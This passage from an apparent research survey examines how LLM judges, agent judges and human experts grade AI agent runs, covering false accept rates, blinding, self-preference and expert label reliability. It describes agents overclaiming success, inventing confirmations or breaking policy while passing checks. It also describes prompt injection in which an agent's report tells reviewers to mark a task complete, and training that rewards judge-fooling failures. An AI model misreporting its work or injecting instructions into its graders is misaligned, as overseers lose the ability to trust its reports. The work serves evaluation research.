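GPT-6 Sol was strict partly because it enforced a policy rule that the database check doesn't test for, which forbids the agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful runs and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. On the retail tasks, it scored GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude, although GPT-4o was actually 9.0 points behind.

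General-purpose judges were strict on web tasks too. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested them on 292 runs and found that they recognised only 35 to 65% of the real successes. Of the runs they passed, 77 to 89% were real successes, which implies a false accept rate below 10%. Developers therefore can't assume that every judge is lenient, although leniency is common.

Li also directly tested whether an agent's final message misleads newer judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol assessed software patches by 21 agents for 100 issues. They graded each patch alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message to the patch changed the false accept rate by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals rule out average increases above about 3.5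 points.

This is good evidence against a large effect when the judge can inspect the work itself. It is compatible with the result of Advani's rewriting test, which replaced an admission of failure with a claim of success, whereas Li compared a message with no message. Perhaps judges assume success unless an agent admits failure, so claiming success barely raises the grade while admitting failure lowers it a lot. If so, an agent could improve its grades just by learning not to admit failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a report disclosing partial coverage may get a lower rating than one claiming to be complete.

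Judges can also accept failed work when the agent makes no claim of success. In Li's main test, judges saw only the issue and the patch, for 35 agents working on 250 issues. The median false accept rate across agents was about 66% for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. Judges also accepted stronger agents' failures more often than weaker agents' on the same issues. The correlation between an agent's false accept rate and its real success rate averaged 0.82 across the three judges. The test compared different public agents, so it does not prove that training one agent would have the same effect. But it gives a developer reason to suspect that an improved agent's remaining failures will be harder to catch, even if the agent doesn't boast more in its reports.

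### Blinding and the remedies tried

None of Advani's prompts named the agent's model, and neither did the material Li gave the coding judges, so both sets of results come from judges who were blind to the name. These judges could still see the run's length, the agent's habits and its closing claim. Even with the name hidden, an agent that falsely claims success more often can therefore appear to have improved.

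Removing the closing message takes away one misleading cue, but it also hides part of what the agent did. An agent that issues the correct refund but tells the customer the wrong amount would appear to have made no mistake. The improvement in Advani's test was too small to justify removing the message when informing the customer is part of the task.

Advani's checklist included whether the tool results indicated success and whether the actions matched the request, but it left the average AUROC unchanged. Telling the judge to check each step worked better in *trajectory-judge*, at least for faults that left the agent's reply unchanged. However, the same 14-billion-parameter judge rarely noticed promises that the agent had no basis for making. It flagged one of the four promises tested every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions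 flagged all 100 fault-free runs, while the larger model flagged none. Each faulty run was a scripted success with a single inserted error, so real failures may be harder to catch.

Adjusting for length can remove a real improvement along with any bias. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks when it checks its work and 40% when it doesn't, and that checking always makes a run longer. Before training it checks its work in 20% of runs, and afterwards in 80%, so its success rate rises from 44% to 56%. But long runs succeed 60% of the time and short runs 40%, both before and after training, so comparing runs of equal length would show no gain.

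Developers can more safely look for verbosity bias among runs whose outcomes they already know. If a judge passes long failed runs more often than short ones, a developer can test whether length itself is the cause, for example by padding the short runs. KC recommends correcting for length in the judge's prompt but did not test this.

Even a judge that can query the database itself may not check the work thoroughly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which an agent judge investigated less when its prompt described the work as complete, and gave the work a completeness score of 95.

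## Agent judges that inspect files and system state

For a judge to count as an agent judge under the definition of You and colleagues, at least one of its steps must obtain new evidence, verify a specific point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check, and the verdict must depend on the result. They write the process as

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(sₙ).

Here sₜ is the information available to the judge at step t, starting with the run and the task. The judge's policy π selects an action aₜ, such as a database query, and Ω executes it and returns the result oₜ. The function u adds oₜ to the available information, and after n steps g maps that information to the verdict ŷ.

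Giving an LLM judge a longer prompt doesn't make it an agent judge, because it still can't look up anything left out of the prompt.

A panel of LLM judges has the same limitation. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six LLM judges grade agents' plans for calling tools, and compared their grades with those of a programmed check. On hard requests, the panel's average agreed with the check 79.5% of the time, and the best single judge agreed 79.8% of the time. You et al. don't count panels that only vote as agent judges, but they do count panels whose members respond to each other's reasons. Discussion may correct a misreading, but it can't uncover a fact that no member has seen.

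### One judgment, step by step

An agent judge with access to the airline's systems could grade the run with the missing $686 refund like this:

1. It splits the task into requirements. The agent had to confirm the customer's identity, make sure the fare allowed a refund, update the reservation, refund $686 to the right card, and tell the customer truthfully what it had done.
2. It works out where to find the evidence for each requirement. The identity check should be in the transcript, the fare rules in the policy, and the refund in the payment records.
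3. It runs the checks. A search for refunds on this booking returns nothing. An empty result could also mean that the judge searched the wrong table, so it confirms that the same query finds a refund on another booking.
4. It records each result next to the requirement, with the evidence.
5. It decides. The refund is missing, so the run fails, even if the agent met every other requirement apart from telling the truth.

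If an agent calls a refund tool and receives a confirmation, but the payment system then fails to save the refund, the transcript will look fine. Only a judge with access to the payment records could discover that the refund wasn't saved.

Agent judges differ in how much of this procedure the developer fixes in advance. In an earlier survey, You and colleagues distinguish procedural judges, which follow a set sequence of checks; reactive judges, which choose the next check based on earlier results; and self-evolving judges, which also write or revise their own criteria. A judge that writes new criteria for every run might suit an unusual task better, but in a before-and-after comparison it could hold the two arms to different standards.

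Some agent judges use their tools only to search the record. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) graded an agent that tries to break into a test network, as a hired security tester would. The agent's runs averaged 138 tool calls, too many for some judge models to read at once, so the judge had tools for looking up parts of a run. The researchers divided the job into smaller and smaller requirements until each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent had stayed away from a particular machine. This design helps a judge find things in a long record, but the judge still can't see anything the record leaves out.

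### The first test

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Agent-as-a-Judge* and tested the idea on software. They created DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements. In one task, the agent had to generate images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them and save them in a particular folder. Three developer agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o.

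Three human experts graded the results separately, and each pair disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the requirements. They then debated to a consensus, which became the reference grade. The agent judge mapped each project's files, found and read the relevant ones, and decided whether the agent being graded had met each requirement. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
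|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, without the trajectory | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| LLM judge, with the trajectory | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agent judge, without the trajectory | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent judge, with the trajectory | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Individual experts | 83–93% | 76–91% | 78–90% |

The LLM judge's 60% agreement with the experts on OpenHands is very weak. OpenHands met 43% of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 57% of the time. When the LLM judge had the trajectory, it also estimated that OpenHands met 43% of the requirements. This was almost exactly right, even though 29% of its individual verdicts were wrong, because its false accepts and false rejections cancelled out.

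Much of the agent judge's advantage came from opening the right files. Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's components one at a time and tested it on OpenHands. Agreement started at 65%, then rose to 76% with a map of the project's files, 82% when the judge could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the files relevant to each requirement. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake could lead to others.

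The comparison with individual experts is somewhat unfair to the agent judge, since the experts helped form the consensus and the judge did not. But Zhuge and colleagues chose the judge's components by testing them on DevAI itself, which probably makes its results look better than they should. None of the components ran the agents' code, so the judge could confirm that a results file existed but could not rerun the program to check whether it produced that file.

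### The same judges with and without tools

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a broader and more recent comparison, using 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office programs. For all but the web tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions on a fresh system to recreate the state it had left. The same model then judged the run with and without tools for exploring that state.

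They report F1, which combines the true accept rate s with precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded:

F1 = 2 · precision · s / (precision + s).

Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. A better model can matter as much as tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any. But tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

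F1 can make a lenient judge look better than it is. About 47% of the database runs were real successes, so a judge that passed every run would score 64. DeepSeek scored 66 on these runs without tools and 73 with them. Its separate error rates are more informative:

| Tasks | s without tools | s with tools | f without tools | f with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 70% | 91% | 50% | 49% |
| Databases | 89% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
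| PowerPoint | 46% | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Excel | 72% | 79% | 33% | 19% |

On the file tasks, tools helped DeepSeek recognise successes but barely changed how often it accepted failures. The margin s − f doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.4. If both rates were the same before and after training, a real gain of 10 points would show up as about 4 points with tools, compared with 2 without them. But a judge that accepts half of all failures could produce large false gains if training changes what the failures look like.

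GPT-5 mini did better on the Excel tasks, where tools cut its false accept rate from 37% to 9%, though there were only 38 runs.

The judges usually looked at the evidence. On the file tasks, only about 5% of DeepSeek's errors came from failing to use a necessary tool, while about 56% came from misinterpreting what a tool returned and another 37% from reasoning badly from the right evidence. In one case, an agent was asked to fix a bug in a program that detects objects in 3D scans, but it changed an unrelated line. The judge studied that change at length and never checked the line that contained the bug.

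The recorded verdict can be wrong even when the judge reaches the right conclusion. In another case, the agent had to find a certain paper and rename it "answer.html". The judge searched for the file and stated that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of room before giving its final answer, or that the software extracting the verdict picked up the wrong text.

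### How much comes from splitting up the task

Agent judges usually check one requirement at a time, and an LLM judge can do that without tools. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on research agents, which search for information and write reports. They took existing runs and reports, planted one error in each, and had every judge score the original and the altered version separately. A judge counted as correct only if it gave the original the higher score.

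The best judges were correct in 45.7% of cases for errors in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% for errors in its tool use and 47.5% for errors in its report. Ties counted as mistakes, so accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that the judges did no better than a coin toss, but a tie does mean that the judge didn't penalise the error. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the reasoning errors, which is plausible only if it gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

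Scoring individual steps instead of the whole run raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reasoning errors from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Scoring the whole run was better for errors visible only in context, such as a report that drifts off topic. So part of an agent judge's advantage may come from working in small steps, although an LLM judge that does the same still can't check the sources a report cites.

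### What a judge should be shown

Developers disagree about whether a judge should see the agent's steps. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, withholds them. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sees the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made, and one criterion at a time. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eight agents tested and came first, passing 24% of tasks to GPT-5.2's 23%, so even slight self-preference could have decided the ranking. Vidgen and colleagues argue that withholding the steps reduces this risk.

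The judge was very accurate on the 747 verdicts that were compared with experts' labels. It passed 208 of the 212 criteria that agents had met and only 7 of the 535 they had not. But a run must meet all of its criteria, about four on average, so small errors add up. If errors are independent, the judge would wrongly reject about 7% of runs that meet all four of their criteria.

The evidence on self-preference is much thinner. The judge wrongly accepted one of the 84 criteria applied to Gemini 3 Flash's own work, and with so few cases, the true rate could be several times higher. Although the judge didn't see the steps, it still read output that its own model had written. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how the judge performs when it does see the steps, so the result doesn't show that withholding them helped.

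A judge doesn't need tools if the decisive evidence reaches it some other way. A log of changes, for example, would reveal the missing refund as well as a database query would. But judging how an agent worked requires looking at its steps. The log wouldn't show whether the agent had confirmed the customer's identity before changing the reservation. Caldwell and colleagues' security criteria have the same problem, because an agent can reach its goal by attacking a machine that was off limits.

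Other evidence supports giving judges more material to inspect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for errors in texts based on source documents. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of faulty texts a judge flags and the share of sound texts it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the sources and between 0.78 and 0.80 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge made far less difference than including the sources.

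In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the answer wasn't in its sources. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also received the sources, it found the price range that the system had overlooked.

Giving a judge more material doesn't always help. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. Giving it a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. These tests used single texts, not agent runs, but a long run also contains plenty of material unrelated to a given requirement.

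Giving a judge a correct answer to compare with can make it worse. When Verma and colleagues gave their judges the correct plan, GPT-5.4's agreement with the programmed check fell by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The researchers think the judges followed the reference too rigidly. But when they gave Gemini the correct plan for a different task, its agreement was the same as with the right plan on medium and hard requests, and slightly higher on easy ones. If Gemini had followed the wrong plan rigidly, it would have rejected almost everything. It may have become stricter whenever it was given a reference, without making much use of the contents.

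Whether to show a judge a particular item, such as the agent's messages or its tool calls, depends on two comparisons:

- The item is evidence if it tends to differ between successes and failures that otherwise look the same to the judge.
- The item is a cue to the author if it tends to differ between the arms, or between models, among runs that have the same outcome and otherwise look the same.

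Many items are both evidence of what happened and clues to which agent produced the run. The message about the refund shows what the customer was told, and its wording may identify the agent. A payment record is strong evidence of whether the refund exists and gives few clues to the agent's identity. A long passage in which the agent thinks aloud may contain many stylistic cues but add little evidence about the refund.

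A judge that makes fewer errors can therefore produce a worse comparison. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks both before and after training. One judge sees the complete run, and recognises and favours the trained agent's style. It accepts 10% of the untrained agent's failures and 16% of the trained agent's. Another judge sees only the output and a log of changes, and accepts 25% of failures from both agents. If each judge accepts the same share of successes from both agents, the first reports a false gain of 3.6 points and the second reports none.

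Withholding the steps from the judge can also raise an agent's score when the agent has got worse. For example, if a task requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, and training teaches it to skip that check, a judge that sees only the refund will still pass the run. A sensible compromise is to show the judge the steps for requirements that concern them, and only the resulting state for the others.

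### Biases that remain

With tools, a judge can check a claim instead of trusting it, provided it runs the right check and reads the result correctly. Tools are less useful when there is nothing to look up. You et al. compared judges on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two fixed answers. The best agent judge scored 66.7%, and the best model trained to reason about answers without tools scored 67.7%.

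Subjective judgment remains a problem because no query can establish whether a market scan is comprehensive enough. Self-preference can also remain, since the files a judge opens contain the agent's prose, code and comments. A model that looked for refunds in the wrong table as an agent might also look there as a judge.

A judge with tools can also misunderstand the task. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each file where it was. The judge compared the contents of all the files and established exactly what the agent had done. It considered the strict reading of the instruction, under which the run had failed, but passed the run because it found the agent's interpretation "defensible".

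A judge with access to files is also harder to blind, because it chooses what to open and might find the model's name in a configuration file, an error log or the code's version history. The developer has to remove the name from everything the judge can read. Keeping a memory between runs could also undermine blinding, because the judge might learn to recognise the trained agent's habits.

### Costs and side effects

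In Zhuge and colleagues' study, the agent judge cost $30.58 for the whole benchmark and the LLM judge cost $29.63. The costs were close because the LLM judge received a lot of text it didn't need. The human experts took 86.5 hours, which would have cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. The agent judge took 118 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the LLM judge. The extra time may not matter for a single comparison, but it would slow down training that has to wait for each verdict.

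Thorough checking costs more. Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek judged better as they raised the limit on its exchanges with the system from 1 to 32. Longer reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 72.4 at low reasoning effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high. Because of the budget, the main comparison included only two models with tools. Every office run also needed its own cloud machine.

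A judge that can take actions can also change the state it is inspecting. Suppose it calls the airline's refund tool to check whether the tool works. The airline pays the customer $686, and the refund appears in the payment records. The judge's next query returns that refund, so the judge passes the run because of its own action.

Giving the judge read-only access prevents this, but it rules out checks that require running or changing something. Judges can do those checks if each judgment gets a separate copy of the system, as in Shi and colleagues' replays. A replay must end in the same state as the original run, so the researchers dropped office tasks that behaved unpredictably. Web pages are harder to preserve, so a judge that checks sources online might see different content from what the agent saw.

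You et al. also warn about prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. An agent's report could include an instruction for any reviewer to mark the task as complete. Giving the judge read-only access or a separate copy would protect the airline's data, but it wouldn't stop the judge from following that instruction.

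## Human judges and the grades treated as correct

Measuring a judge's errors requires a reference grade. When no program can check a run, a person usually provides that grade, and people usually trust it because the grader is an expert.

But a grade isn't correct just because an expert gave it, since experts sometimes find that they were wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) quote an annotator who reviewed a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator at first trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, but an LLM-based judge then pointed out a cheaper car in the same search results.

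A grade is correct if it matches whether the run meets a stated definition of success. An expert's verdict is evidence about that, often the best available. The verdict can be wrong because the expert missed something or had a different definition in mind. More careful reading can fix only the first problem.

### Passing the tests and passing review

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that applied two definitions of success to the same software patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, which uses automated tests to check whether a patch has fixed the issue. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects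 had already merged. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it or request changes.

METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not which ones. It also removed leftover debugging files so that the maintainers wouldn't penalise the agents for them, which removed one sign of AI authorship. The maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, in separate batches, and METR found no evidence that they became stricter or more lenient as they reviewed more.

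The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches probably came close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the issues were old and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use.

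METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment follows from the formula q = s·p + f·(1 − p) if the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, which makes s = 0.68, f = 0 and p = q/0.68. They accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, so about 57% of those patches would be good. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, that share would be (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 50%. In a small extra sample of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 issues, but bad patches that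 pass the tests are probably harder to catch.

The blinding was imperfect. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them less likely to look for bugs. They may also have recognised the human patches, which were part of their projects, or noticed habits typical of AI code. If recognition raised the acceptance rate for human patches from 60% to 68%, using the 60% baseline would reduce the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 20, so the effect would have to be much larger to account for the whole gap.

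Some of the gap reflects different definitions of success. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. They rejected others because the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code, failures the tests had missed. METR also points out that each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer could normally revise a patch after a review. The results therefore don't show that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches.

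If the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance changes as agents improve, test scores will misstate the rate of improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers judged that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Across all five models, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). So there is strong evidence that the tests overstate how often these agents produce mergeable work, but only weak evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

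A model can also lead on benchmarks and still fall short of a human standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

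If the graders knew which model had done the work, their expectations of that model could have affected its score. Detailed criteria would limit this influence, though probably less for graphic design than for a calculation. METR's 68% is also a reason to be careful with an absolute standard, because blinded graders might sometimes fail finished work by Epoch's own staff.

### How reliable are expert labels?

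Much of what researchers know about judges of web agents comes from expert labels collected by Lù and colleagues. Six researchers who specialise in web agents labelled 1,302 runs by four models on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed. To measure consistency, a second person labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena. The two labellers agreed on whether the run had succeeded in 89.3% of cases.

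If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 10.7% means each is wrong about 6% of the time. This calculation can't detect mistakes that both annotators make, and the check covered only one model on one benchmark.

None of the 12 LLM judges reached 70% precision against these labels, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks reached 83.8% precision, though they also rejected many successful runs.

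The rules also rejected successes unevenly across models. On WebArena, the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the rule-based check scored it 4 points lower. The check reversed the ranking even though it didn't use the models' identities. If the two models had been one agent before and after training, the check would have reported a 4-point gain where the experts found a 9-point loss, or the reverse.

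The experts may not have been blind to which model they were grading, since Lù and colleagues don't report hiding the models' names. The experts also saw the agent's reasoning beside its actions and screenshots, and that reasoning sometimes misled the LLM judges. In one case, a user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. The experts could check the screenshots, but a tired expert might also accept the agent's account.

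If experts and a judge make the same mistakes, the judge looks more accurate than it is. Suppose an agent fails on 100 tasks, the experts wrongly pass 15 of these runs, and the judge wrongly passes 30, including the same 15. By the experts' grades, there are only 85 failures and the judge passed 15 of them, so its measured f is 18%, while its true f is 30%. If training makes the agent's reports more convincing to both, the judge will make more errors and the measurement will miss more of them.

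Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 randomly sampled runs that had ended within the step limit and that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successes. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the user had asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened a listing with a phone screenshot.

Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of about 27%, but it is the share of passes that were wrong, whereas f is the share of failures that pass. Among the runs in the collection that ended within the limit, the annotators labeled 312 as successes and 283 as failures. If about 27% of the 312 were really failures and all the failure labels were right, the annotators passed 83 of 366 failures, so f is about 23%.

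The 27% comes from only 30 runs, and its 95% interval is wide, from about 14% to 44%. A single expert reviewed the runs using Microsoft's guidelines, so some of the rejections may reflect a stricter definition of success. Because the sample contained only runs the original annotators had passed, the review couldn't find any successes they had rejected.

### When annotators see the judge's verdict

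Rosset and colleagues built an LLM-based judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It gives separate verdicts on outcome and process. Outcome is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and process is how well the agent worked given what it could control. An agent that does everything right but runs into a login page can succeed on process and fail on outcome.

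To test the verifier, two outside annotators each judged 106 web runs. They first gave their own verdicts, then saw the verifier's verdicts and reasons and said whether they agreed.

| Agreement between | Before seeing the verifier's verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, on outcome | 80% (κ = 0.57) | 83% (κ = 0.53) |
| Two annotators, on process | 73% (κ = 0.45) | 73% (κ = 0.40) |
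| Verifier and annotators, on outcome | 79% (κ = 0.39) | 91% (κ = 0.63) |
| Verifier and annotators, on process | 74% (κ = 0.43) | 78% (κ = 0.50) |

Human judges agreed less about process than about outcome. Judging process means deciding whether each step was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time, which leaves more room for opinion. Human grades are therefore a less reliable reference for checking whether training improved how an agent works than for checking whether it finished the task.

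Seeing the verifier's verdict led annotators to change 34 of their outcome judgments. In 31 of these, the verifier had reported a failure and they changed a pass to a failure. Many of the changes may have been corrections, as with the Porsche and with another run in which the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. But people can also defer to a confident explanation, and this test can't distinguish deference from correction. A researcher could do so by showing some annotators verdicts with known errors and counting how often they accepted them.

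Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, that comparison uses the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. With the earlier, independent labels, raw agreement is still about the same, but the verifier's kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs the annotators independently called successes. Either the annotators were too lenient or the verifier was too strict, and we can't tell which from the labels they gave after seeing its reasons.

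The verifier did better on a second set of 140 runs, with an f of 1%. But Microsoft's annotators labelled those runs using the principles behind the verifier, and the verifier's designer used the same runs to refine it. The result is therefore good evidence that the verifier applies Microsoft's definition of success, but weaker evidence that it would suit a developer who defines success differently.

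### The right result by the wrong route

Even careful judges can disagree about runs that reach the correct end state but break the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* calls a run a corrupt success if it passes τ-bench's own check but violates at least one of six conditions. These require the agent to follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claims to have done, report data accurately, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions.

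The table gives success rates under τ-bench's definition and under this stricter one, which produced the range of 27 to 78% corrupt successes.

| Model | Retail, τ-bench's check | Retail, with the six conditions | Airline, τ-bench's check | Airline, with the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

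On the retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi by 7 points under the first definition and loses by 11 under the second. If training turned an agent like Mistral into one like Kimi, a developer using the first definition would report that the agent got worse, and a developer using the second would report that it improved, even though both had read every run correctly.

Some corrupt successes arguably shouldn't count as failures. A customer who receives the right refund may not care that the agent misdescribed a rule that didn't affect the request, but would care if the agent invented a confirmation number. The airline would care if the agent changed a booking without permission. The six conditions treat all violations as equally serious, which the paper describes as a limitation. A developer could instead report violations separately from task success, or decide before the comparison which violations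 make a run fail. Deciding afterwards would let the developer pick whichever definition favours the trained agent.

The figures also depend on the judge, GPT-5, which checked the conditions for all three models, including its own runs, so self-preference may have helped it. Self-preference can't explain why Kimi and Mistral changed places, since GPT-5 produced neither model's runs. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95% of each model's cases. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as a contradiction. The review covered only flagged runs, so it could not show how many violations the judge had missed.

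### Checking a judge with a few dozen runs

Researchers who train agents with an LLM judge sometimes have people check a sample of its scores. In *Mobile-R1*, Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model in three stages to operate phone apps. In the last stage, GPT-4o scored each run from 0 to 4, and these scores supplied most of the information in the reward.

To test GPT-4o as a judge, three annotators rescored 30 runs spread across the five possible scores. They used the same instructions and did not see GPT-4o's scores. The human majority score matched GPT-4o's exactly on 21 runs and differed by one level on the other 9. The rank correlation was 0.92, so GPT-4o's scores clearly separated very bad runs from very good ones.

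Gu and colleagues report the average size of the disagreements, but not whether GPT-4o scored too high or too low, and they give no breakdown by training stage. The overall agreement could therefore hide a serious difference between GPT-4o's errors on early and late runs. If 15 of the runs came from early in training and 15 from late, GPT-4o could have scored four early runs one level too low and five late runs one level too high. It would still match the annotators on 21 runs and miss by one level on the other 9, but it would have created a false gain of 0.6 levels in the average score.

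A breakdown by stage would help, but 15 runs per stage would be too few to rule out a modest difference in leniency. If the disagreements were as large as those Gu and colleagues found, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.4 levels.

Gu and colleagues argue that the judge's absolute errors matter less because their training method compares several attempts at the same task. If GPT-4o gives every attempt an extra point, the comparison doesn't change. They cite the high rank correlation as evidence that the judge orders runs correctly. But the 30 runs covered the full range of scores, which makes them easier to rank. Four attempts by the same agent at the same task may be much closer in quality.

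The annotators were also blinded only to GPT-4o's scores. The paper doesn't report hiding the training stage, and the annotators read the agent's reasoning, which could have influenced them as well as GPT-4o. Observer bias in medicine is a reason to take this seriously. Another problem is that the annotators had the same instructions as GPT-4o, which were to consider raising the score when an agent makes a worthwhile attempt at a complex task but doesn't finish it. People who follow that instruction will agree with a judge that does the same, even when both give a failed run a generous score.

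The main results in *Mobile-R1* compare the agent's actions with ones that people had annotated, so they don't depend on GPT-4o as a judge. By this measure, the last training stage raised the share of entirely correct runs from 29.4% to 30.6%. The reward curve also rises during that stage, but it is based on GPT-4o's scores. Without a check of those scores at different points in training, the curve is weaker evidence that the agent improved.

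Another common check covers only runs the judge has accepted. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, generated training examples for agents that operate desktop computers and used a language model to filter out failures. Annotators who couldn't see the model's verdicts then judged 100 runs and agreed with the model on 87 (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%). Wei and colleagues describe drawing the sample after filtering, so it seems to have contained only runs the model had passed. If the annotators knew this, they could infer the model's verdict on every run.

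Knowing that roughly 13% of the accepted runs are bad is useful for choosing training examples, but it does not determine the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge passes 90% of real successes. If the agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, a precision of 87% means that the judge accepts about 6% of failures. If the agent succeeds on 70%, the same precision means that the judge accepts about 31%. If training raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 70%, a developer who found 87% precision both before and after might conclude that the judge had stayed the same, when its false accept rate had risen fivefold. Detecting that change would require an audit sample from each arm that included rejected runs.

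## Training an agent against a lenient judge

Developers use judges to train agents as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward comes from a judge, a false accept distorts the measurement of the agent's performance and also makes the agent more likely to fail in the same way again.

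### How a false accept becomes a habit

The experiments described below all used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works like this:

1. The agent attempts one task several times, say eight.
2. The judge gives each attempt a reward, R.
3. The method turns each reward into an advantage, (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.
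5. The adjusted agent moves on to other tasks, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

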